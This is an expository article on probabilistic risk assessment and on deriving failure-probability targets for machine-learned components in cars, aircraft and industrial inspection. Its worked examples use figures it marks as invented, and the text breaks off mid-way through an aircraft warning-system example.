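# Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Safety Boundaries for Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems

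## Risk, hazards and learned components

Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods for estimating how often an engineered system will cause harm and how severe that harm will be. It took its modern form in the American nuclear industry of the 1960s and 1970s, where serious accidents were too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them. Engineers now have to apply it to learned components, a new kind of part that is increasingly common in cars, aircraft and industrial machines. A learned component is a part whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules, together with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. A typical example is a camera system that detects pedestrians.

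A system is safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can injure people, damage the environment or cause another catastrophe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight controls, ventilators, train brakes and reactor shutdown systems among its examples. Conventional engineering has made some of these systems very safe. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, a rate at which a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. Any learned component added to such a system has to meet that standard.

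### Hazard, severity and risk

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car moving towards a pedestrian whom its cameras have missed. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk includes both the severity and the probability of each possible harm. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) define hazard slightly more broadly, as any source of danger, and use an ocean crossing to distinguish it from risk. The ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a large liner. Safeguards reduce the risk, but in their view can never eliminate it.

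Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk is still the usual starting point. It consists of the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (s, p, x), where s is the scenario, p its probability and x the damage, and the risk is the set of all triplets. The following example uses invented figures for an automated forklift with three accident scenarios, no two of which can happen in the same year.

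| Scenario | Chance per year | People injured | Chance per year of at least that many injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck knocks over a worker | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0111 |
| Load falls on a crew | 0.001 | 3 | 0.0011 |
| Truck breaks through into a canteen | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.0001 |

The last column is the running total of the probabilities, added from the bottom row up. Kaplan and Garrick called the plot of this total against the number injured a risk curve.

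Many engineers prefer to express risk as a single number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives the common version, which is probability multiplied by consequence. For the forklift, that makes 0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 3 + 0.0001 × 10 = 0.014 injuries a year. A machine whose only accident scenario injures 14 people, with a probability of 0.001 a year, gets the same score. Kaplan and Garrick found the multiplication misleading for this reason and preferred "probability and consequence" to "probability times consequence". The product is convenient for budgets, but it hides the difference between frequent minor injuries and a rare disaster, which regulators often care about a good deal.

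The National Academies call a system safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, which society has to set for each application. A military aircraft, for example, may be allowed more risk than the same model in airline service. Kaplan and Garrick were wary of any such threshold. They argued that a rational person accepts a combination of risk, cost and benefit, never a risk by itself, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely.

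### Fault trees and event trees

For a system of any substantial size, the analyst has to calculate the probability of a scenario from the probabilities of smaller events. A fault tree works backwards from one unwanted event, the top event, to the combinations of faults that could produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) constructs these trees from two basic kinds of junction, called gates.

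The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs. For example, a valve may be stuck closed because of hardware failure, human error or a test that left it shut. Suppose these causes have probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.0005 per demand, meaning each occasion when the valve has to work. If they are independent, the chance that none of them is present is 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.9995, or about 0.9965. The valve is therefore closed with probability 0.0035, which at this accuracy equals the sum of the three. Even if the causes are dependent, the probability cannot exceed the sum of their individual probabilities.

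The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur. In the handbook, a plant loses its on-site direct-current power only when two diesel generators and a battery have all failed. If each generator has a failure probability of 0.02 and the battery 0.01, the probability of losing power is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.000004, or four in a million.

That multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one machine's failure doesn't change the chances of the others failing. If all three stand in one basement, and a flood disables them together with probability 0.0001, the chance of losing power rises to roughly 0.000104. This is 26 times the first answer, although the flood is a hundred times less likely than a battery failure. When inputs depend on each other, the correct second factor is the probability of B *given* A, and the handbook tells analysts to define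 the input this way. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns in particular about sets of identical parts. A single manufacturing defect can make every valve of one type fail at once, so redundant valves of that type may add little protection.

Event trees run in the opposite direction, from an initiating event through the responses of the safeguards to the possible outcomes. Suppose a battery room has a fire once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. The detector works in 95% of fires. When it does, the sprinklers put out the fire with probability 0.9. When it doesn't, someone has to start the sprinklers by hand, and this succeeds with probability only 0.5.

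| Detector | Sprinklers | Calculation | Fires per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | succeed | 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 0.0855 |
| works | fail | 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 0.0095 |
| fails | succeed | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| fails | fail | 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.0025 |

Every probability after the first depends on the earlier events on its branch. An analyst who used 0.9 for the sprinklers on every branch would put the worst outcome at 0.0005 a year, a fifth of the correct figure. In a full assessment, as NASA describes, analysts use an event tree to set out the sequences and fault trees to calculate the failure probabilities of safeguards that are too complicated to estimate directly from data.

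Neither diagram covers everything that could happen. A fault tree includes only the faults its author found credible, and critics have argued about the missing ones for as long as the method has existed.

### The Reactor Safety Study

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) traces the attempt to put probabilities on reactor accidents to 1953, when the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford plutonium works proposed breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure and its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields. Designers continued to work from a list of "credible" accidents that a plant had to withstand, using engineering judgement instead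 of probabilities. Fault trees arrived in the 1960s from the Minuteman missile programme, and in 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, set up a full study under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The result was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. It was published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over from the older body that January. The study took sixty people and about four million dollars. American reactors of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel, so Rasmussen's team could not measure the risk directly and had to estimate it. The team put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles. It judged its accident probabilities accurate to within a factor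 of five in either direction.

That last claim drew the most lasting criticism. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, which reported the next year. According to the NRC's account, the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the study greatly understated the margins of error. It also found that the study's staff had evaded some cogent criticisms and had written so unclearly that reviewers struggled to follow the reasoning. Lewis still commended the methodology in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and conceded that the peer review had been inadequate.

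Defenders of the study disagreed with its critics about the direction of the error, but agreed that the team had been far too sure of its figures. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the average result was most likely pessimistic, by a factor of 12, but also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had identified weaknesses of the kind that led to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor core in Pennsylvania partly melted. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits this with restoring the study's reputation. The accident was better evidence for the study's list of scenarios than for its probabilities, since one accident is little help in judging whether a probability was right. The method nevertheless spread.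 Vesely and colleagues published their handbook partly because the Lewis group had recommended wider use of fault and event trees. NUREG-1150, a successor study of five plants published in final form in 1990, updated and extended the 1975 work, and this time the NRC convened a special committee to review the draft. In 1995 the agency formally endorsed the use of probabilistic risk assessment in its regulation.

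### Components whose specification is data

To use such a tree for a modern car, an analyst needs a probability for the event "the camera system misses the pedestrian". Conventional software starts from a written specification, and reviewers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Nobody knows how to write a requirement that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so engineers collect labelled examples. An algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of parameters until the component makes few errors on those examples. The National Academies describe the training examples as the learned component's specification.

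Such a specification always has gaps because no one can collect every possible image, so the component has to generalise from the sample. Its builders rely on a kind of smoothness, in which an input between known examples should get a response between theirs. Often it does, but the algorithm may also have learned a pattern that holds only in the sample. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. Labelling mistakes also do harm, as does the tendency of training to favour common cases over rare ones.

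Some errors are therefore part of normal operation. A 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, counts as excellent, while the National Academies cite failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems in established practice. Taken at face value, the gap is a factor of 50 million. The comparison is rough, because the ImageNet rate is per photograph, while safety standards commonly use dangerous failures per hour of operation, and a car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many successive frames. But converting the units seems unlikely to close such a large gap, and the National Academies committee considers it essentially impossible to bridge by statistical learning alone.

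The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn. Roughly, it describes which kinds of input occur and how often. Examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) if each is drawn from the same distribution and is unaffected by the others. A thousand consecutive video frames of one cyclist are far from being a thousand independent examples. If the test inputs and the inputs in service are both i.i.d. draws from the same distribution, the test error rate is a fair estimate of the error rate in service.

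*Distribution shift* is a mismatch between the training distribution and the inputs that the component meets after deployment. The National Academies distinguish three causes. The training data may have covered some of the intended conditions poorly, they may have come from a simulator that differs from the real world, or the mix of cases may change. A change in the mix can raise the error rate even if every input is of a familiar kind. Suppose a component errs on 1% of daytime images and 20% of night images, and night images make up 1% of the data. Its overall error rate is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 1.2%. In a fleet that does 30% of its driving at night, the same component has an error rate of 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 6.7%. Hospitals have the same problem when they buy an imaging system trained on a university clinic's patients and their own patients are mostly veterans or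 rural residents.

Two kinds of uncertainty remain even without a shift. *Aleatory* uncertainty (also written "aleatoric") lies in the situation as the sensors present it, and more training data will not reduce it. For example, a camera cannot see round a corner, however many images the model was trained on. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. In risk analysis, Kaplan and Garrick drew a closely related distinction. They reserved "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of confidence, so that an analyst can be 90% confident that a failure occurs no more than once in 10,000 demands. The Rasmussen team's trouble over error bars concerned the degree of confidence. A learned component also needs both a bound on its failure frequency and a degree of confidence in that bound.

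More data cannot settle everything in advance, because roads and hospitals are what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or disease turn up even within the conditions the designers had in mind. Anyone who wants to put a learned component into a safety-critical system therefore has to ask how often it fails under the conditions it was built for and what happens outside them.

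## What it means for a learned component to have a failure probability

Assigning a failure probability to a component means treating its failures as chance events, which is natural for a valve but odd for a neural network. Once its parameters are fixed after training, a typical network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. If the network misses a pedestrian in one image, it will miss her every time it processes that image, so there seems to be no chance event for a failure probability to describe.

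A learned component's failure probability is usually attributed to randomness in its inputs. For example, nobody knows which image a camera will send to a network next, and the network gets some of the possible images wrong. Its failure probability is the chance that the next image is one of those.

### The formula

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability as a sum over all possible inputs x:

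failure probability = Σ P(x) × e(x)

P(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and e(x) is 1 if the component's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. To keep the sum short, suppose a component that reads speed-limit signs could receive only four inputs.

| Input | P(x) | Response | P(x) × e(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 0.90 | right | 0 |
| Sign against low sun | 0.07 | right | 0 |
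| Sign with a sticker on it | 0.02 | wrong | 0.02 |
| Sign half covered by snow | 0.01 | wrong | 0.01 |

The failure probability is 0.03. A real camera can produce too many images for anyone to compute the sum, so engineers have to estimate the probability from a sample.

The distribution P is the *operational profile*, a software engineering term for what inputs a system receives in use and how often. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition, with an integral instead of a sum for continuous inputs. It treats the result as an extension of "probability of failure on demand", an established measure for conventional software.

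The reasoning behind the formula has three premises:

1. The response depends only on the current input, and the same input always gets the same response.
2. Every input has a correct response, so each response is either right or wrong.
3. In service, each input turns up with a stable long-run frequency.

Wrong responses therefore also have a stable long-run frequency, called the failure probability, which equals the combined frequency of the inputs that cause them.

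All three premises can fail. A component that keeps learning in service violates the first. So does one that carries over information from earlier frames, unless the analyst counts the whole history as the input. The second assumes that someone can say what the correct response is, but people may well disagree about whether a smudge 200 metres away is a pedestrian. The third, stable frequencies, is the hardest to guarantee. Pai accepts that the inputs may drift over the years and concludes that a failure probability applies only while their distribution stays the same.

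The definition doesn't require successive inputs to be independent. Consecutive video frames can be almost identical without changing the long-run share of errors. But the errors then come in runs, and the chance of two in a row is much higher than the failure probability squared.

### The objection from aviation

In civil aviation, software has long not been given a failure probability. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, each program instead gets a development assurance level, which rises with the severity of what its failure could cause and determines how rigorously the developers have to work. Aircraft designers set numerical limits on the probability of dangerous events and divide them among the parts of a system, but as Pai explains, only the hardware receives a share. The fault trees leave out logic errors in conventional software.

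Aviation engineers still recognize that software can fail. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, an aircraft's hazard analysis has to consider failures of the functions that software performs, and a function that does the wrong thing is often more serious than one that stops. *Introduction to DO-178C*, a page by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, points out that mechanical and electronic parts have known failure rates, but there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. A design error is present from the start and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. An engineer who finds one corrects it and does not need to estimate its frequency.

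Pai agrees that a network's errors are systematic in this sense. But he argues that the errors still have a long-run frequency because the inputs are random, and that an analyst may enter this frequency in a fault tree. He does so for a system that warns taxiing pilots of no-entry signs, and acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice. He also proves that a two-way classifier's failure probability equals its generalisation error, or expected error rate on unseen inputs, if each wrong answer counts as one and each right answer as zero. Machine-learning researchers already try to reduce this error.

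The reply convincingly explains what the number means. It would apply equally well to conventional software, whose inputs vary just as much, and Dong and colleagues note that reliability engineers have an established practice of testing ordinary programs on inputs drawn from the operational profile. But the reply does not resolve the practical complaint from aviation that nobody can calculate the number from the design.

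That complaint applies less to learned components, because many fail often enough for testers to count the failures. It still applies in full to a component that must fail less than once in a billion demands, since confirming that rate would require an enormous sample. Pai assumes random, independent failures only to set requirements. He says the assumption must not be used to verify that a finished component meets them, because real camera images are correlated.

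### One component, several failure probabilities

The formula's result depends on both the component's errors and the operational profile, so distribution shift can change the error rate of an unaltered component. For example, a pedestrian detector might err on 1% of inputs by day and 10% by night. Its failure probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 1.9%, in a fleet where one input in ten comes at night, and 5.5% in a fleet where half do. Night-time errors make up about 53% of all errors in the first fleet and 91% in the second.

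It may even be impossible to say which of two components is more reliable without specifying the profile. A second detector that errs on 3% of inputs at any hour is worse than the first in a fleet that seldom drives at night, but better once night-time inputs exceed two in nine (about 22%).

The 10% night-time error rate is an average over conditions such as lit streets, unlit lanes and rain. If a fleet moved from the city to the countryside, that rate could change even if the share of night driving stayed the same. An operator therefore needs a way to notice when the profile has changed, and a safety engineer may prefer not to rely on a single profile. The National Academies suggest that developers work with a range of probability distributions over scenarios and train a component until its risk is tolerable under all of them. If the night share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the failure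 probability to plan for is 5.5%, its value at a 50% share.

### Accuracy, confidence and harm

Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on a fixed test set. It gives the failure probability only if the test set resembles the operational profile, which it often doesn't. Dong and colleagues observe that developers normally balance their training data so that the component performs well on every category of input, including rare ones. If the detector's test set were half day and half night, its benchmark error would be 5.5%, nearly three times its failure probability in a fleet with one night-time input in ten. A test set composed mostly of easy daytime pictures would understate the failure probability.

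A classifier also attaches a confidence score to each answer, for example "pedestrian, 0.95". This score often differs from the probability that the answer is right. A component is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that answers scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time. If it gives that score to 1,000 images and is right about only 900, it is overconfident.

Engineers can correct poor calibration after training. Platt scaling converts a binary classifier's score into a probability using a curve with two adjustable parameters, and temperature scaling does a similar job for classifiers with many labels. The National Academies note that these methods need very little data because they have so few parameters to fit. A car that predicts where other road users will go could even keep recalibrating in service, because their true paths are known within seconds. For more complex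 outputs, such as the shape of a tumour, calibration is still ad hoc.

A classifier's score for a single input is related to its failure probability over the whole stream. If the classifier is calibrated over the operational profile, its failure probability is the average of one minus the score. A classifier calibrated over one profile may not be calibrated over another. The pedestrian detector is right 99% of the time by day and 90% of the time at night. Suppose it gave every answer a score of 0.981. With one input in ten at night, it would be right on 98.1% of inputs and therefore perfectly calibrated, although the score would be too low by day and too high at night. In the fleet that drives half at night, it would be right on only 94.5% of inputs, so the same score would be overconfident. For this reason the National Academies say that calibration has to refer to the distribution the component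 meets after deployment.

The failure probability also differs from the probability of harm, because many wrong responses are harmless. In an example from Dong and colleagues, reading a red traffic light as green is a safety failure, but reading a green one as red is only a performance failure. Even a dangerous response usually leads to harm only if other things go wrong as well.

Suppose the detector misses 1.9% of pedestrians, one missed pedestrian in 1,000 is on a collision course with the car, and the driver fails to react in 5% of those cases. The chance of a collision is then 0.019 × 0.001 × 0.05, or about one in a million encounters. The 5% must be the rate at which drivers fail to react when the detector has failed. Many of the detector's failures happen at night, when people also see badly, so the rate for drivers in general would probably be too low.

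### Demands, hours and miles

A failure probability needs a unit. The formula gives the probability per input, which may mean per image. A protective system that acts only occasionally is easier to describe per demand, but operators and regulators commonly want a rate per hour or per mile. To convert a per-demand probability into such a rate, an analyst has to know how often demands occur. The table uses invented figures for a component that misses one pedestrian in 100,000 on any road.

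| Road | Pedestrians met per hour | Speed | Misses per hour | Misses per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 20 | 20 mph | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| Motorway | 0.1 | 60 mph | 0.000001 | 0.000000017 |

The component is equally good in both places, but its miss rate in the city is 200 times higher per hour and 600 times higher per mile. If a developer quotes only a rate per mile from a fleet that drives mostly on motorways, readers learn very little about the component.

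A failure probability per image is hard to convert into one per encounter, because misses in successive frames may be correlated. Suppose a component misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, and the pedestrian appears in ten successive frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If a miss in one frame always means a miss in all ten, the chance is 10%. Real cases lie between these values, and the probability per image is not enough to work out where. False alarms are better measured per hour or per mile, because when a car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, there is no encounter to count the error against.

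### Dividing the inputs into cells

The day-and-night calculation split the inputs into two groups and weighted each group's error rate by the group's share of the operational profile. Dong and colleagues do the same with thousands of very small groups, which they call cells. If cell i has a share wᵢ of the profile and an error rate λᵢ, the failure probability is Σ wᵢλᵢ.

Their simplest example is a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to put points on a square into one of two classes. The method has four steps:

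1. Divide the square into cells narrower than the smallest gap between two examples of different classes, so that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. The gap was 0.004013 of the square's side and the cells were 0.004 wide, which made 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them.
2. Estimate each cell's share of the profile by smoothing the observed examples into a continuous density.
3. Feed the network random points from each cell and count its errors.
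4. Add up the error rates, weighted by the shares.

The unweighted average error rate over all cells was 0.30%. Weighting by the profile raised it to 0.49%, because errors were concentrated near the class boundary, where inputs were also most common.

The same network was wrong on 1.8% of ordinary test examples, almost four times the weighted estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the network's robustness, that is, small changes to an input seldom change its answer. This explanation isn't fully satisfying, because the method assumes that the data represent the operational profile. If the test examples also represent it, their error rate is already a fair estimate of the same probability, and the two figures should differ only by sampling error.

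The treatment of cells with no labelled examples may be part of the problem. The method gives each of these cells the label that the network most often assigns to random points there, so a cell in which the network is always wrong counts as error-free. Dong and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some region. The results on their two other synthetic datasets are consistent with this explanation. With sparse training data, the test error was 8.0% and the estimate was 0.83%, while with dense data the figures were much closer, at 0.79% and 0.52%.

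Photographs have far too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image into a few numbers (eight for the camera of a simulated underwater robot), estimate the profile in that smaller space and test only a random selection of cells. This makes the calculation feasible, but the result also depends on how well the compression preserves what matters in the image.

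### Dividing the inputs into situations

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses larger groups that people can recognise, such as "rain at night", which it calls situations. Each situation has its own failure probability and a measure of that probability's uncertainty, and the method weights both by how often the situation occurs. The team tested it on a network that detects objects in photographs from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The results for detecting people were as follows.

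| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated chance of finding a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure does not show how the network performs in fog, where it succeeded in 5 of 22 cases, or 23%. That result is very uncertain because the sample is so small. The method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every count so that small samples do not produce extreme estimates, which gives a success rate of (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 25% for fog. A truck in fog at night appeared only once and the network missed it, so the estimated success rate is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or one in three, with a warning that there is almost no evidence for it.

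When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, they necessarily got the same 65% as before, because the weights came from the same photographs. The recombined estimate was about 21 times as uncertain, since it accounts for situations with little test data and for doubt about how often each situation occurs. The separate figures become more useful when the profile changes. In an invented harbour town where 10% of the people a car meets appear in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the chance of finding a person is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.61. The overall figure falls by only four percentage points, but the car would miss three-quarters of the people it meets in fog. An operator could collect more data in fog or keep the cars off the road in it.

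A car may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it estimates the chance of rain at 0.8, CUBICS counts a miss as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. Wrong labels distort the estimates more where data are scarce. When the team moved even a small number of clear-day results into the foggy category, the estimate for fog became noticeably more favorable.

The method still treats every miss within a situation alike. Herd and colleagues point out that missing a nearby pedestrian in full view is worse than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden, and that misses may cluster in conditions the categories do not separate, such as dark clothing at night. Finer categories would help, but ten yes-or-no conditions already give 1,024 situations, many with hardly any data. The overall figure also leaves out any condition nobody thought to list.

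## From an acceptable accident rate to a requirement on the model

A safety target is the highest probability of a harmful event that a regulator or society accepts. Targets normally apply to a whole aircraft or car, per flight hour or per mile, but the developers of a learned component need a limit on that component's errors, often per image. Engineers derive this limit from the target in several steps, and a wrong assumption at any step can make the limit hundreds of times too high.

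### The aviation scale

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that one or more failures could cause. Aircraft designers classify each failure condition by its worst credible effect, and each class has a maximum allowed probability per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect | Maximum per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ |
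| Major | Clearly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduced safety margins, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The European advisory text *AMJ 25.1309* derives the last figure from accident records. According to Sassofia (2024), a training company, these showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and system failures caused about 10% of those accidents. The authorities decided that new designs should do no worse, which allows 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per flight hour from all system failures together. Engineers can check that total only after analysing every system on the aircraft, so the authorities assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could prevent it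 from flying on and landing safely. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the same figure to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The figure is less exact than it looks, because it comes from a historical accident rate and a round number of failure conditions. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each at its limit, the total would be 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the intended rate of 10⁻⁷. A new learned function may add failure conditions, so it can raise the total even if it meets its own limit.

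### Ratings for cars

Car makers use a different scheme, set out in the standard ISO 26262 and summarised in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). Engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and controllability is how easily the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm. The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D.

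The standard scores severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3. A controllability score of 3 means that hardly anyone could prevent the harm. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Suppose a camera system warns drivers of pedestrians. A missed pedestrian could die (3), cars meet pedestrians all the time (4), and an attentive driver would usually brake anyway (1), so the total is 8 and the level is B. If the same system is used in a car without a driver, nobody is there to brake, so controllability scores 3 and the level rises to D.

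The level determines how rigorously the developers must work and how independent their reviewers must be. As in aviation, only random hardware failures get a numerical limit, which is 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D. An engineer who wants a maximum miss rate for the pedestrian detector therefore has to derive it another way.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British regulators ask whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it is worth. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to a neural network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds.

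They compare three ways of checking the pictures. An inspector can examine every picture at £350 each, the network can decide alone, or the inspector can examine only the pictures in which the network reports cracking or lack of penetration (weld metal missing from the joint), the two more dangerous defects. The third defect, porosity, consists of gas pores in the metal. They assume that the inspector never errs, which is unrealistic but makes the comparison as hard as possible for the network. The table shows the expected cost per picture, including repairs and later failures.

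| True state of the weld | Inspector | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Most of the £3,156 for cracking comes from cracks the network misses. In tests, it classified 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound. The team adds one imaginary result to each of the four possible answers, as Herd and colleagues did with their driving scenes, and gets a miss probability of (2 + 1) / (64 + 4), or 4.4%. In their model, an unrepaired crack costs £48,750 on average, so the misses cost about 0.044 × £48,750, or £2,150 per cracked weld.

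The best method therefore depends on what share of welds are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheaper than the inspector once more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. At 90% it costs £109 less per picture than the inspector, and at 80% it costs £88 more.

The company can use the same calculation to work out how much further testing is worth. The network found all 60 test cases of lack of penetration, but 60 is a small sample, and the one imaginary miss adds about £1,500 to the expected cost. More tests might show that the network is reliable enough to replace the inspector here. Di Francesco and colleagues value perfect knowledge of its reliability at £5,107 for a project with 100 such welds. If the tests cost more than that, they consider the model's risk ALARP and stop testing. For sound welds they expect no benefit from further tests, because no plausible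 result would change the choice of method.

This stopping rule is looser than British practice, where a company may normally omit a precaution only if its cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. Its result also depends heavily on the price assigned to a failure, which is easier to set for a leaking vessel than for a death. Total costs and benefits also don't show who bears the risk.

### Better than a human driver

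A popular target for automated cars is to be safer than human drivers. This usefully compares a risk with the actual alternative, as Kaplan and Garrick would have recognised, but its meaning depends on the driver chosen for comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the stricter benchmark of a "careful and competent" driver.

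A car that is safer than the chosen driver on average may still be more dangerous for some people. The following figures are invented for a city that replaces all its human drivers.

| Killed per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 80 | 40 |
| Pedestrians | 15 | 20 |
| Cyclists | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 72 |

Deaths fall by 28%, but a cyclist's risk more than doubles. The cyclists may never ride in one of these cars, and nobody asked them to accept a greater risk so that car occupants could have a smaller one. Defenders of using the average can reply that keeping the human drivers would mean 28 more deaths a year, and that those victims are individuals too, although nobody can name them in advance.

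A regulator could require total deaths to fall without any group's risk rising. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it turns one target into several, and the smaller groups have so few deaths that a real increase could take years to appear in the statistics. For a learned component, it means setting separate limits for missed cyclists and missed pedestrians, since a single detection rate could hide a shift in risk from one group to the other.

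### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A detector can miss a pedestrian in dark clothing without malfunctioning if every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Several newer documents address this problem.

| Document | What it asks of developers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Rate the hazards that malfunctions could cause, and work with matching rigour | Second edition published in 2018 |
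| ISO 21448 | Reduce the risk from functions that work as designed but perform too poorly | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Build a convincing safety argument for AI in a vehicle, extending ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Published in 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Support every safety claim about an autonomous product with evidence and reasoning | Third edition published in 2023 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Control the data, training and performance of learned components in aviation | Draft |

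ISO 21448 covers emergency-braking and automated-driving functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms, and it requires developers to keep looking for weaknesses after the car is on the road. UL 4600 is a guide to writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The National Academies describe a safety case as an evolving record of design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. None of these documents sets a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector.

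Aviation's document has taken the longest. SAE International, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 (SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114). The committee described its draft in a presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue covers only components that learn from labelled examples before deployment and stay fixed afterwards. It also excludes any component that needs a development assurance level above C, the level for major failures, so a developer could not use it to justify a learned component whose failure would by itself be hazardous or catastrophic.

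SAE's first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. EASA, the regulator, proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until March. It had not yet responded to them in September, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on its plans.

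The committee's presentation classes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, as is traditional in aviation. But it also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. Engineers who take the second view need a way to calculate the threshold, and Pai's warning system for taxiing aircraft is one of the few examples that include the full calculation.

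### The aircraft braking example

The aircraft has a forward-facing camera, and a network looks for No Entry signs in its images. When the software confirms a sign, it warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. The full system could also brake by itself, but Pai considers only the warning. He obtains the learned component's target in three steps:

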